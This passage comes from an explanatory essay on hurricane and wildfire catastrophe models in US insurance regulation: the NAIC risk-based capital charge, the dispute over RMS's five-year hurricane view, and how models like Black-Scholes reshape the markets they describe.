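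The choice of figure can matter more than the choice of model. The table shows each figure for the four-storm insurer from the start of this history, before tax and reinsurance, first with the worst storm costing $40 billion and then with it costing $80 billion.

| Figure | Where regulators or agencies use it | Worst storm $40bn | Worst storm $80bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year loss | A.M. Best's 2009 test for wind; US capital charge | $15bn | $15bn |
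| 1-in-200-year loss | European Union | $15bn | $15bn |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | Bermuda | $25bn | $41bn |

Only the Bermudian figure responds when the worst storm doubles in cost, and a regulator could switch to it without any new science.

### The US capital charge

The NAIC writes the standard formula that state regulators use to set insurers' minimum capital. Since 2017 the formula has included a charge for hurricanes and earthquakes that comes directly from catastrophe models. NAIC's *Calculation of Catastrophe Risk Charge RCAT* (2025) requires an insurer to run an approved model on the property it insures and report its losses for the worst year in 50, 100, 250 and 500. Only the worst year in 100 counts toward the charge. The NAIC prefers a figure for all the losses in a year, but a company may use the largest single event if it normally manages its risk that way.

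The insurer takes its 1-in-100-year loss after reinsurance in full. It then adds 1.8% of the amount that reinsurers would owe it, in case some of them fail to pay. Suppose a hurricane would cost a company $600 million, of which reinsurers would pay $400 million. Its hurricane charge is $200 million plus $7.2 million, or $207.2 million. If its earthquake charge is $150 million, the company does not simply add the two, because the worst hurricane year and the worst earthquake year are unlikely to coincide. It squares each charge, adds the squares and takes the square root:

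√(207.2² + 150²) ≈ $256 million

The approved models for 2025 came from AIR, RMS, CoreLogic and KCC, the second firm Karen Clark founded. For hurricanes, insurers could also use Florida's public model or one from the engineering firm Applied Research Associates. A company may combine the results of several models and choose its own assumptions, but the NAIC requires it to use the same data and assumptions that it uses for its own risk management and to explain any exceptions. Insurers with little property in disaster-prone areas are exempt.

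An insurer can also use a model it has built or adjusted itself, but only with written permission from its state regulator. It must supply a validation report and evidence that its staff or consultants know how to test such models. At least once every five years, it must also compare its results with those of at least one approved vendor model and explain the differences. Once it has permission, it cannot go back to a vendor model without the regulator's agreement.

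The formula then combines this charge with others, such as those for investments and unpaid claims, and regulators compare the insurer's capital with half the total. According to Wu, an insurer whose capital is below 200% of that amount must send regulators a plan for improving its position. If its capital is below 70%, regulators must take control of the company.

The catastrophe charge had modest effects at first. NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Property and Casualty Risk-Based Capital (E) Working Group* (2026) gives industry totals for 2016 with and without the charge. The individual catastrophe charges added up to $59.1 billion, but the minimum capital that regulators use as their benchmark rose by only $9.0 billion, or 7%, partly because the formula combines most charges by the same square-root method and then halves the result. The number of companies whose capital was low enough for regulators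 to act rose from 58 to 60, out of 2,492.

Using the 2017 change, Wu found a larger response. For each extra $1 million of required capital, insurers held $3.34 million more and raised their prices by 0.218 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because most companies already held far more than the minimum and may have raised their capital to keep that margin. Wu also estimated that if regulators dropped capital rules and relied on credit ratings instead, the share of insurers failing would rise by 0.09 percentage points and prices would fall by about 5.1%. These estimates come from simulations of a simplified market, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

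The national rule came 25 years after Andrew. By then A.M. Best had been testing insurers against a 1-in-100-year wind loss for at least eight years, and state officials had been reviewing models for two decades. The NAIC largely wrote into its formula what insurers already did. That helps to explain why so few companies fell short, and why the rule kept the 1-in-100-year figure even though it doesn't reflect rarer losses. Changing the measure would have required thousands of companies to give up the one they knew.

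### Wildfire and what may follow

Once the charge existed, regulators could add other hazards to it. A NAIC task force suggested adding wildfire in March 2021. Regulators and industry experts compared the vendors' models, and at first insurers had to report wildfire losses for information only. A second review in 2025 had all four vendors model the same set of properties. According to NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2025), the results were more consistent than in the first comparison in 2022, which gave the reviewers more confidence in the models. According to Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary* (2026), the responsible NAIC groups voted to include wildfire in the charge on 23 and 24 March 2026, and NAIC's Financial Condition Committee approved the change at the same meeting. It applies to reports for 2026.

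Agreement among models is weaker evidence than the reviewers' reasoning implies. Four firms that study the same fires, hire from the same profession and see one another's published results could reach the same wrong answer. But the reviewers also examined how each model worked, and the immediate stakes were small. NAIC staff found that adding a wildfire charge would have pushed two companies into extra scrutiny on their 2024 figures and none on their 2025 figures. The square root again reduces the effect. If the insurer in the example above had a wildfire charge of $100 million, its total would rise from $256 million to $275 million.

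In July 2026 the NAIC asked for comment on a plan to add severe thunderstorms, including their tornadoes and hail, from 2027. NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026) reports that all four vendors' models met the reviewers' criteria. Verisk's model produced higher total losses than the others, and the chair of the reviewing group encouraged the vendors to keep working together on their assumptions and data.

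California was slow to let insurers use models to set their overall prices. Until December 2024, as Heitfield notes, it let them use wildfire models to decide which homeowners should pay more than others, but required them to justify their overall price level from past claims. The state then changed its rules, 32 years after Andrew had discredited past claims as a guide to hurricane losses.

### A sequence to test elsewhere

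Without the hurricanes, the history gives a sequence that can be compared with other disasters:

1. Specialists are selling a new method before the disaster, and most of the field ignores it. AIR had about 30 clients in 1992.
2. The disaster shows publicly that the usual method was badly wrong, and the new method gives a closer answer.
3. Those who must put up money against the next disaster want a figure from the new method first. Reinsurers did so in Florida.
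4. Outside assessors build the figure into their grades, so even companies that could manage without the money need the figure. Rating agencies had begun to do this by 1998.
5. Officials who control prices or licences find the figure in the applications they receive, and they set up a procedure for approving versions of the method. Florida did so in 1995.
6. People elsewhere write the approved versions into contracts and rules, as bond issuers and Louisiana's regulator did.
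7. A national rule names the approved versions and one summary figure, and officials extend it to new hazards, as the NAIC did in 2017 and 2026.

The test at each step is who adopted the method and whether they could have carried on without it. The order is not strict, since Florida's commission and the rating agencies were working at the same time. The sequence would poorly explain a case in which a government imposed a method straight after a disaster, before any private party depended on it. It would also fail if nobody had a method ready to sell. Cases can also be compared by how long the steps took. After Andrew, the first five took no more than about six years, and the last took 25.

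### What the models improved

Consumer groups helped persuade regulators to accept the models, even though the models justified large price increases, because they wanted stable prices. Prices based on recent claims jump after a disaster, but model-based prices already include the risk of disasters, so in principle a storm should not change them. Homeowners would pay more than before in calm periods and less after a disaster, and insurers would collect money for a great storm before it came.

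A common curve also let regulators compare companies' risks, and let a reinsurer in London or Bermuda price a Florida portfolio without local knowledge. The models gave insurers a basis for charging less for stronger houses. In 2001 Florida required discounts for features such as storm shutters and better roof fastenings, and engineers used models to calculate how large the discounts should be.

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 tested whether insurers had become safer. The two seasons cost insurers a record $80 billion in 2005 prices, but Gray reports no string of bankruptcies like that of 1992. Models were one of several reasons for the difference. Florida had adopted stricter building codes, insurers had made homeowners bear more of the first losses through hurricane deductibles, and much of the damage in 2005 fell outside Florida. Insurers had also bought much more reinsurance, using modelled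 losses to decide how much they needed. Reinsurers paid about a third of the insured losses in 2004 and two-thirds in 2005.

The models' estimates were often poor. In some coastal counties they missed 30% to 60% of the losses because insurers had supplied bad data about the buildings they covered. The models also underestimated how far repair costs would rise after several storms in a row. Insurers survived mainly because they held more capital and reinsurance than in 1992, and even a rough estimate of a large loss had been enough to make them get that protection. Prices were less steady than promised, and by 2006 consumer groups were accusing insurers of breaking their promise.

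## The attempts to revise the models, 2004 to 2011

One reason why coastal insurance prices jumped in 2006 was that RMS, AIR's main competitor, had changed its estimate of how often hurricanes strike.

The storms of 2004 and 2005 had already exposed faults in the models' damage estimates, caused partly by poor building data, rising repair costs and flooding. American home policies usually cover wind damage but not flood damage, which a federal programme insures. Some flood damage still ends up in wind claims because it can be hard to tell afterwards whether wind or water wrecked a house. RMS later added tools for measuring this "leakage", according to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Hurricane Model Update* (2011).

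Modellers could correct such faults as new claims came in. Reinsurers were also asking whether hurricanes had become more frequent, which modellers could not determine from claims. Gray reports that Munich Re, the largest reinsurer, publicly called for the models to change.

### Why RMS dropped the long-run average

Since Clark's first model, vendors had based storm frequencies on the whole record from about 1900. In *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007) explained why their employer, RMS, had stopped doing so. The number of hurricanes reaching the United States had risen and fallen for decades at a time and had been high since 1995.

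| Period | US hurricane landfalls a year | Of which major (winds above 110 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 1960s | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1970 to 1994 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1995 to 2006 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Average, 1900 to 2005 | 1.7 | 0.66 |

Climate scientists disagreed about why Atlantic hurricane activity had increased. Some attributed it to a natural cycle in North Atlantic temperatures that lasts decades. Others blamed greenhouse warming and thought air pollution had kept the ocean cool during the quiet 1970s and 1980s. Under either theory, activity would probably stay high for at least another ten years.

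The case for more major hurricanes making landfall was weaker. Between 1995 and 2003, only about 10% of the Atlantic's major hurricanes reached the United States at that strength, compared with 27% since 1950. The high figure in the table therefore came largely from two seasons, 2004 and 2005.

RMS chose to forecast five years ahead for two reasons. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, returns roughly every five years, so a five-year average smooths out its effect. Insurers also seldom plan their capital or sell catastrophe bonds for longer than five years.

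### Four scientists in Bermuda

RMS knew of few published methods for forecasting landfalls several years ahead, and those had performed poorly. It turned to expert elicitation, a structured way of converting several experts' judgments into numbers. Engineers commonly use it for earthquakes, but meteorologists had rarely used it.

In October 2005, RMS gathered four scientists who were attending a conference in Bermuda. James Elsner of Florida State University studied hurricane statistics, and Kerry Emanuel of MIT had just published evidence that hurricanes were becoming more destructive. Thomas Knutson modelled hurricanes and climate for the US government, and Mark Saunders of University College London made seasonal forecasts. RMS supplied storm records, a mediator, and an analyst who ran calculations on request. It did not tell the scientists how their answers would change insurers' losses.

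The group began with the whole Atlantic and settled on a rate that gave 90% of the weight to the average since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For major hurricanes those averages were 4.1 and 2.7 a year, and RMS put the combined rate at 3.9.

Each scientist gave the probability that the coming rate of landfalls would exceed benchmarks such as the long-run average and the average since 1995. RMS converted each person's answers into an expected rate and averaged the four. The result was about 2.1 hurricanes a year, 0.9 of them major. RMS calculated that major landfalls would be 35% more frequent than the long-run average and weaker ones 20% more frequent. Different ways of averaging the answers changed the result by only a few percent.

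RMS also checked the figure for major hurricanes. If 3.9 form each year and 27% of them are still major at landfall, about one a year will strike the United States, close to the scientists' 0.9. This is weaker support than it looks, because the 3.9 came from the same four scientists. The result also depends on the 27%, since at the 10% rate of 1995 to 2003, only 0.4 major hurricanes would strike each year, fewer than the long-run average.

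Elsner later told a reporter that the group was "just winging it". *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, a newspaper investigation (St. John, 2010), describes a four-hour session in a hotel room. Elsner had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, since his research suggested that they would shift north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. Lonfat and colleagues also say that the meeting was too short to settle the regional pattern, which RMS worked out afterwards.

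A year later RMS repeated the exercise over a full day with seven experts, and the main results changed by only 1% or 2%. That is modest reassurance, since RMS chose both panels and three of the seven experts had been on the Bermuda panel.

### From a storm rate to a premium

*Estimating rates of land falling US hurricanes on a 5-year timescale* (Coughlin, Turner and colleagues, 2010) describes RMS's catalogue of more than 500,000 artificial hurricanes, each with its own yearly rate. RMS applied the new view by raising these rates without changing the storms. It made the largest increases in the Southeast and on Florida's east coast, and much smaller ones in the Northeast.

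The same increase in storm frequency raised different loss figures by different percentages. If every severe storm becomes 35% more frequent, the loss that used to have a 1-in-135 chance each year now has a 1-in-100 chance. That loss may not be much larger than the old 1-in-100 loss, and RMS found that losses at the 1-in-50 to 1-in-100 level rose by 15% to 25%. The average annual loss depends more directly on storm frequency. In the four-storm example, raising the chance of the smallest storm by 20% and of the others by 35% lifts it from $0.61 billion to $0.81 billion. Claims Journal (2006) reported that RMS announced average increases of 40% for the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and 25% to 30% further north. Gray gives a range of 21% to 40% for the whole coast.

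Reinsurers and insurers raised their own loss estimates by 30% to 40% before the software was ready. In December 2005, five months before RMS released the model, A.M. Best adopted the five-year view for its test of two successive 1-in-100-year hurricanes. St. John reports that the industry was $82 billion short of the capital it needed on that test. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses, bought more reinsurance from its parent company, and raised prices in Florida by 47%. St. John accepts that prices would have risen after Hurricane Katrina anyway, so RMS was responsible for only part of the increase.

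### The objections

AIR and the third vendor, EQECAT, released their own five-year versions in 2006. AIR told clients that its long-run model was still more credible, and Clark, who then ran the firm, urged A.M. Best not to require an untested method. AIR had a commercial interest in this position, but it also gave up sales by declining to recommend its own higher figures. It dropped the forecast in 2007. Lalonde, an AIR executive, told regulators that catastrophe models "are not forecasting tools" and that warm seas had only a weak statistical link with landfalls (Lalonde 2007).

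The Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice objected to the purpose of the change as well as the science. They reminded regulators of the stable prices promised after Andrew and urged them to reject a model that raised prices after two bad seasons. Birnbaum (2007), in *Regulation of Computer Catastrophe Models*, worked out that if RMS applied its method consistently, prices might stand at 140% of the long-run level in a busy period and 70% in a quiet one, so they would halve and then double. Birnbaum also doubted that any vendor would have introduced a five-year view that lowered losses.

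Birnbaum's most lasting point was that some modelling choices are matters of public policy. A five-year average may suit an insurer, but a homeowner with a thirty-year mortgage has good reason to want a longer one, and neither is more scientific. RMS consulted the insurance industry when it chose, but homeowners had no say. The groups also accused RMS of helping insurers collude on prices. Consultation alone does not prove that, and RMS called their account a "misrepresentation" of its role, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Groups Allege Insurance Wind Models More Politics Than Science* (2006).

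Florida's review commission never accepted the model. RMS withdrew it in 2007 after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. Their draft report questioned how RMS had picked its four scientists and why there were so few. Hemant Shah, who ran RMS, accused the state of suppressing a credible view of the risk to keep insurance cheap, and argued that homeowners would not strengthen their houses if insurance prices did not reflect the danger.

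Florida's refusal had limited effect because the state did not control reinsurers, which kept using the five-year view. Insurers passed much of the extra cost to customers, and many stopped covering houses near the coast. Citizens, the state-run insurer of last resort, took on so many of these houses that it became Florida's largest home insurer. If RMS was right about the storms, the risk had moved to a public body that would need to raise money from other Floridians after a great hurricane.

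### Four hurricanes in five years

At RMS's rate, the United States should have had ten or eleven hurricane landfalls between 2006 and 2010. It had four, none of which was a major hurricane or hit Florida.

Clark, who had left AIR and set up a consultancy, compared the vendors' forecasts with insured losses. Using a long-run average of $10 billion a year, she calculated that the near-term models implied losses over the five years of $60.4 billion for AIR, $67.2 billion for RMS and $68.2 billion for EQECAT. Actual losses totaled $15.2 billion, according to Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

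The long-run average also did badly, since it implied $50 billion. If storms arrive independently, the chance of four or fewer landfalls in five years is about 7% at the long-run rate and 2% at RMS's. Exactly four landfalls is about three times as likely at the long-run rate as at RMS's, so someone who thought the two views equally plausible in 2006 should have been about 75% confident in the long-run average by the end of 2010. The five quiet years were real evidence against the five-year view, but not enough to refute it.

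RMS defended itself similarly, telling PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that it estimated an average rate and did not predict what would happen in any particular five years. This is fair, but it makes the estimate almost impossible to test, because RMS meant to revise the rate every year. EQECAT pointed out that US hurricane losses had averaged $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, above the $12 billion to $13 billion that the vendors' models implied. But the vendors had built the five-year views in response to 2004 and 2005, so losses from those two years cannot test them.

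Some of the scientists had second thoughts. Emanuel told St. John that he would have been "even more skeptical" if he had known more in 2005, and he came to doubt any five-year prediction of major hurricanes. But Knutson said he would give the same answer again.

By 2008 RMS had changed the task, giving seven scientists 39 statistical models and asking each to distribute 30 tiddlywinks among the models they trusted most. One of them, the environmental scientist Roger Pielke, later ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. This suggests that the forecast depended mostly on the list of models, which RMS had drawn up. Pielke thought the list was biased towards high figures.

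That panel lowered the expected number of major landfalls from 0.9 a year to 0.8, which removed more than a third of the increase over the long-run average. RMS gave clients the lower figures in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. A broker told St. John that many users ignored the reduction, although they had been "quick to adopt" the five-year view when it raised loss estimates. By autumn 2010 RMS had stopped using expert panels.

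### Version 11

RMS released version 11 of its hurricane model in February 2011. The changes were based on claims data. Engineers had analysed billions of dollars of claims and concluded that storms weakened less inland, and many buildings were more fragile, than RMS had assumed. RMS compared the results with the losses from more than 20 past hurricanes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011).

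The increases were larger than those of 2006 in many places. Guy Carpenter found that the estimated average annual loss of an insurer with widely spread business rose by about 40%, and its 1-in-100-year loss by 20% to 25%. Estimated average annual losses rose by 29% in Florida, 115% in Texas and as much as 160% in the Mid-Atlantic states, though some coastal estimates fell.

When a model raises its estimate of a storm's losses by 25%, an insurer's own share can rise by far more. The insurer in the earlier example of A.M. Best's test had $500 million of surplus and a 1-in-100-year loss of $100 million after reinsurance. Suppose the storm would cost $300 million before reinsurance, and reinsurers had agreed to pay the $200 million above the first $100 million. If a new model puts the same storm at $375 million, the reinsurers still owe $200 million and the insurer's share rises to $175 million.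 After two such storms and tax relief, the test leaves the insurer with a surplus of about $272 million instead of $370 million. Although it has lost no money and insured no new houses, it may now need more capital, more reinsurance or fewer customers.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that it might downgrade 17 catastrophe bonds because of RMS's new hurricane model. Michael Kerner, an executive at the insurer Zurich, feared that the agency would treat insurers the same way. "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed," he said in Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). The buildings Zurich insured were the same as before, but if the new model was right, the company had been underestimating its risk for years.

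Ming Lee, the head of AIR, compared a model to a currency, whose value depends on confidence, and said that a sound model should not change dramatically. AIR's own 2010 update had changed the estimated average annual losses of Guy Carpenter's clients by amounts ranging from a 21% fall to a 62% rise.

Few insurers used version 11 unchanged. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) reports that insurers averaged it with other vendors' models, returned to the long-run storm rates, or rejected RMS's standard assumptions about flood leakage. Some could not switch models because their internal limits and pricing tools ran on RMS's output. Reinsurers also made their own adjustments. Prices rose by 5% to 10% in mid-2011, but expensive earthquakes and other disasters around the world may have contributed. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012)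 found that by January 2012 the new model had affected prices less than many had expected.

### Who pays

| Revision | Main evidence | Effect on modelled risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year view, 2006 | Judgment of four scientists | Up | Reinsurers and A.M. Best used it before its release; Florida kept it out of home insurance prices |
| Lower storm rates, 2009 | Seven scientists' ranking of 39 models | Down | Many users ignored it |
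| Version 11, 2011 | Claims and wind data | Up for most insurers | Insurers delayed, averaged or adjusted it |

Users were quickest to adopt the five-year view, which had the weakest evidence, and slower to take up version 11, which had the strongest. Market conditions probably explain much of this. In 2006 reinsurance was scarce, and a higher estimate helped reinsurers charge more. In 2011 capital was plentiful and competition kept prices down, so a higher estimate mainly made insurers look weaker. Insurers may also have trusted RMS less by then, after five quiet years.

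Revising a catastrophe model can cause this kind of dispute even if the model is not wrong. Once prices and capital depend on its output, any change moves money between homeowners, insurers, reinsurers and taxpayers, and those who would lose have a reason to contest the science. Sometimes they will be right, as Florida's reviewers probably were about the four scientists. Gray argues that such disputes depend only partly on how well anyone has calculated the risk, and the response to version 11 supports that view.

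### Several views of the same coast

Vendors have since avoided building a single forecast of a changing climate into their main product. In 2007, AIR instead introduced a second catalogue, based only on the years since 1900 in which the Atlantic was warmer than average, which clients can run beside the standard one to compare results. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* puts the warm-year catalogue's hurricane counts about 10% above the standard catalogue's. The warm-year catalogue shows how warm seas have affected hurricanes in the past, but it doesn't predict the effect of further warming, which many climate scientists expect to bring fewer but stronger and wetter hurricanes.

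RMS went back to the long-run average for many of its main services and kept the five-year view as an option, now based on statistics instead of expert panels. Users of the models had once shared a common curve, but they could now choose one that suited them. Gray found in 2021 that reinsurers and investors tended to prefer the higher estimates, while regulators and consumer groups preferred the lower ones.

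Some states require insurers to use the old method. In 2014, South Carolina's insurance department decided that insurers could set home insurance prices only with the long-term version of a model, and it explicitly ruled out others, including "near-term" and "warm-water" versions. The rule protects homeowners from another forecast like that of 2006, but it would also exclude a well-supported estimate that recent decades are a better guide than the early twentieth century. Homeowners still pay for some of the higher estimates because reinsurers can use them, and reinsurance can account for a third or more of a home insurance premium on the coasts of Florida, Louisiana and Texas.

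## How models shape the markets they describe

RMS's five-year view helped raise insurance prices in Florida, although no hurricane hit the state in those five years. The forecast affected prices because people acted on it, and it would have done so whether it was right or wrong. This effect of a model on the thing it describes is called performativity.

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for words that do something instead of describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. The French sociologist Michel Callon later applied the idea to economics. The standard example is a formula for pricing options.

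### The Black–Scholes formula

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price on or before a given date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost either $110 or $90 in a month. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth either $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result without the option by buying half a share for $50 and borrowing $45 of the money. In a month the half-share will be worth $55 or $45, so after repaying the loan, ignoring interest, the trader will have $10 or nothing. This costs the trader $5, so the option should also cost $5. If it sells for $7, a trader can sell the option, put $5 towards the half-share, borrow the other $45 and keep $2 whatever happens to the share price.

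The option's price depends on how far the share can move, but not on how likely it is to rise. If the share could move by $20 instead of $10, the same method would give an option price of $10.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that applies this reasoning to shares whose prices move all the time. Robert C. Merton refined their derivation. The model assumes that trading is free, that each price change is independent of the last, and that very large changes are extremely rare. The only input that is hard to observe is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates.

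MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, describe how traders took up the Black-Scholes model. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted to options, opened in April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices, and on the first day he found that the market's prices were 30% to 40% higher. He phoned Scholes and told him the model was "a joke". Scholes and Merton checked their work and assured him it was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options. Sales like his push market prices down towards the model's prices.

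Traders also learned to run the formula backwards. In the example, an option price of $5 implies that the share will move by $10, and a price of $10 implies a move of $20. Traders could use this "implied volatility" to compare dozens of options on the same share. Black sold subscribers sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on one share with different implied volatilities, buying the one with the lower volatility and selling the other. This trading narrows the difference.

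The economist Mark Rubinstein tested the model on the exchange's records from 1976 to 1978 and found that options on the same share had broadly the same implied volatility. But Black's subscribers had been making money by removing the very differences he was looking for, so they may have helped produce this result. Competition could also explain the fall in option prices, because professional traders competed against one another for the first time on the new exchange. MacKenzie and Bamford think it is impossible to separate the two causes.

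### The crash of 1987

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that the same reasoning could protect investors against a fall in share prices. Suppose an investor has $105,000 and wants to have at least $100,000 in two months. Shares cost $100, and their price moves up or down by $10 each month. The investor buys 500 shares and keeps $55,000 in cash. If the price falls to $90, the total is $100,000, and the investor sells all the shares. If it rises to $110, the total is $110,000, and the investor can safely move everything into shares. The investor gets most of the benefit of a rise, and the total cannot fall below $100,000.

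The method requires the investor to sell as the price falls. One investor can do this without affecting the market, but when many do it, their sales lower the price further, which forces them to sell more. By 1987, advisory firms, including one that Leland co-founded, were running this method, known as "portfolio insurance", for large institutions.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, its worst day ever. The contracts that portfolio insurers mostly sold fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, the probability of a fall that large was about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Leland recalled his firm's trader warning that making all the sales the method required would drive prices to zero. Nobody knows how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused. After the crash, options on the same share no longer had the same implied volatility, and the old pattern has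 not returned.

### Four grades of influence

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, sorts such effects into four grades, each a special case of an earlier one.

| Grade | What it means | In the options market |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the market use the model | Traders bought Black's price sheets |
| Effective | Using the model changes something | Traders compared options by implied volatility |
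| Barnesian | Using the model makes the market more like it | Option prices moved towards the formula before 1987 |
| Counterperformative | Using the model makes the market less like it | Portfolio insurers' sales probably deepened the crash |

The third is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that sustain themselves. A piece of paper is money, for example, because people treat it as money. Researchers can look for this grade by comparing prices before and after a model spreads, but, as with the Chicago exchange, something else may have changed at the same time.

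MacKenzie does not think that every formula would become true if traders used it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the price of every option, users of the formula would have kept paying too much, and other traders would have made easy profits by selling to them, so the error would not have lasted. MacKenzie adds that a model built into software and routine procedures can have effects even if its users doubt it or do not know it is there. In insurance, for example, A.M. Best warned that catastrophe models were only tools while making insurers' ratings depend on them.

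### How a model can undermine itself

Counterperformativity occurs when people's use of a model helps make the model wrong. MacKenzie and Bamford describe three ways this can happen. One is portfolio insurers' hedging in 1987, when traders who followed a model to reduce their own risk moved the market in a way that was nearly impossible under the model.

Gaming is another way models shape markets. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, rating agencies graded securities that bundled thousands of mortgages or other debts, and they let the banks that made these securities download the grading software. Banks could then search for the bundle that paid the highest interest and still earned a top grade. Because riskier borrowers pay more interest, this was nearly the same as searching for the riskiest bundle that would pass. Standard & Poor's 2006 model assumed default rates for certain mortgage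 securities that turned out to be about a hundred times too low. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that these assumptions were defensible on past evidence, but that gaming then helped create securities for which they were badly wrong. Anyone who designs a product to pass a known test can weaken the test in this way, and that may include AI developers.

People can also use a model to make the events it describes less likely. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between buyers and sellers of every option traded on a US exchange and requires trading firms to deposit money against possible losses. In 1999 and 2000, MacKenzie found that it was using models, once championed by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which extreme price moves are far more common than in Black–Scholes. The corporation had adopted them to make such moves less likely. Using a model that treats crashes as likely leads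 to larger deposits, which reduce the chance that one firm's failure will bring down others and turn a bad day into a crash.

### Two objections

In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013) objects to saying that a model "performs" a market. He points out that saying "I promise" is the act of promising, but publishing a formula does not create option prices in that way. Traders have to learn the formula, believe it and trade on it, so the connection is causal. MacKenzie and Bamford accept this point and describe their subject as causal effects. Replacing "performs" with "causes changes in" would not alter the history of options. Mäki also sets aside whether models have had the effects that sociologists attribute to them, so his argument does not count against the evidence for those effects.

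*Performativity Untangled*, a 2026 preprint, draws a distinction similar to his, between statements that change their subject in ways that affect whether they are true and statements that create the thing they refer to. Insurance models do both. When an executive reads a modelled loss and raises prices, the model is one cause among several. The US capital formula, however, defines an insurer's hurricane charge as the modelled 1-in-100-year loss plus a small amount for unreliable reinsurers. Because the rule defines it this way, the charge would still apply if everyone lost confidence in the model.

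Brisset (2017) objects in *On Performativity* that the Black–Scholes model never became self-fulfilling, and that the 1987 crash proves the financial world never fitted the model's underlying theory. This seems right about share prices, because the model assumes that huge falls almost never happen, and traders who priced options with it could not make them rare. But MacKenzie's claim is mainly about option prices, and a crash in 1987 cannot show that those prices failed to match the formula in 1977. Rubinstein's tests suggest that they did match, at least roughly.

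The objection narrows the claim but does not refute it. For about a decade the formula described option prices well even though its assumption about extreme events was false, and calm years gave traders little reason to notice the error. Insurance prices could just as closely follow a catastrophe model that was wrong about severe storms.

### What catastrophe models change

Insurers and regulators use the models, and many insurers have come to rely on fewer of them over time. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reproduces surveys from Bermuda's regulator showing which models insurers and reinsurers there use.

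| Models used | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's | 39% | 59% |
| Two vendors' | 39% | 41% |
| Three vendors' | 21% | none |

In 2017, 41% of the firms used only RMS, 19% used only AIR, and the rest used both. *Insurers' computer models deeply flawed* (St. John, 2010) quotes Roger Pielke's warning that people had come to treat the models as "Black Box truth machines".

Using the models also changes the market. Wu estimated that insurers held more capital after the US capital rule, and many insurers stopped covering coastal houses after RMS raised its storm rates. There is less evidence that the models affect where people build. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026), in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, report that the modelling firm First Street supplies climate risk data to property websites such as Zillow and Redfin and to more than 30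 federal agencies. House buyers can therefore see a modelled risk before they choose a house. This may influence their choice, but that possibility is weaker evidence than a measured change in building.

Prices have moved towards the models' estimates, but losses mostly have not. Florida law requires insurers to base their hurricane prices on accepted models, so prices there resemble the models' estimates. Premiums, however, do not affect hurricanes or the losses they cause. Using the models can make their loss estimates somewhat more accurate, because they need detailed data on buildings, which gives insurers a reason to collect it. Better data improves estimates of what a given storm would cost, but not of how often such storms occur.

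The markets also differ in how quickly a mistake leads to losses. A trader with a bad option formula soon loses money. Suppose the $15 billion storm in the four-storm example has a 1% chance each year, but an insurer's model gives it 0.5%. The insurer will charge too little, yet there is an 82% chance that no such storm will strike in the next twenty years. Until one does, the insurer will look well run, and its low prices may win customers from more careful rivals. MacKenzie's reason for thinking that a bad option formula would not survive therefore does not apply to hurricane frequencies.

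It is harder to say whether using catastrophe models also makes them less accurate. The hedging route has a partial parallel in insurance. When a new model raises everyone's estimated losses, insurers try to buy reinsurance at the same time and its price jumps, as in 2006. The jump breaks the promise of stable prices, but it does not make the estimate of storm losses wrong.

Gaming can affect the losses themselves, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the true average loss in each of ten towns is $1,000 a house each year, but a model estimates $800 in five towns and $1,200 in the other five. If the going price everywhere is $1,100, an insurer that trusts the model will sell only in the first five towns, expecting to pay $800 a house but actually paying $1,000. The model is accurate on average across the ten towns but 20% too low for the houses the insurer covers. Insurers also have a motive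 to choose between models, because a high estimate helps justify higher prices and a low one reduces the capital they must hold. The US rule that insurers use the same assumptions for capital as for their own risk management limits this, but it does not cover price filings.

A.M. Best's test of two disasters in succession is the closest match to deliberate counterperformativity. It leads insurers to hold more money, so the storms in the test would ruin fewer of them, and a repeat of the insurer failures of 1992 becomes less likely. *The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle 2013) describes a less welcome result in Florida, where officials who set insurance prices turned to models to reduce their uncertainty about future losses and ended up identifying more and more risk.

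Counterperformativity therefore probably happens, mainly when insurers pick the customers or models that look best to them. No one seems to have measured how large the resulting error is in a real insurance market.

### An industry with one model

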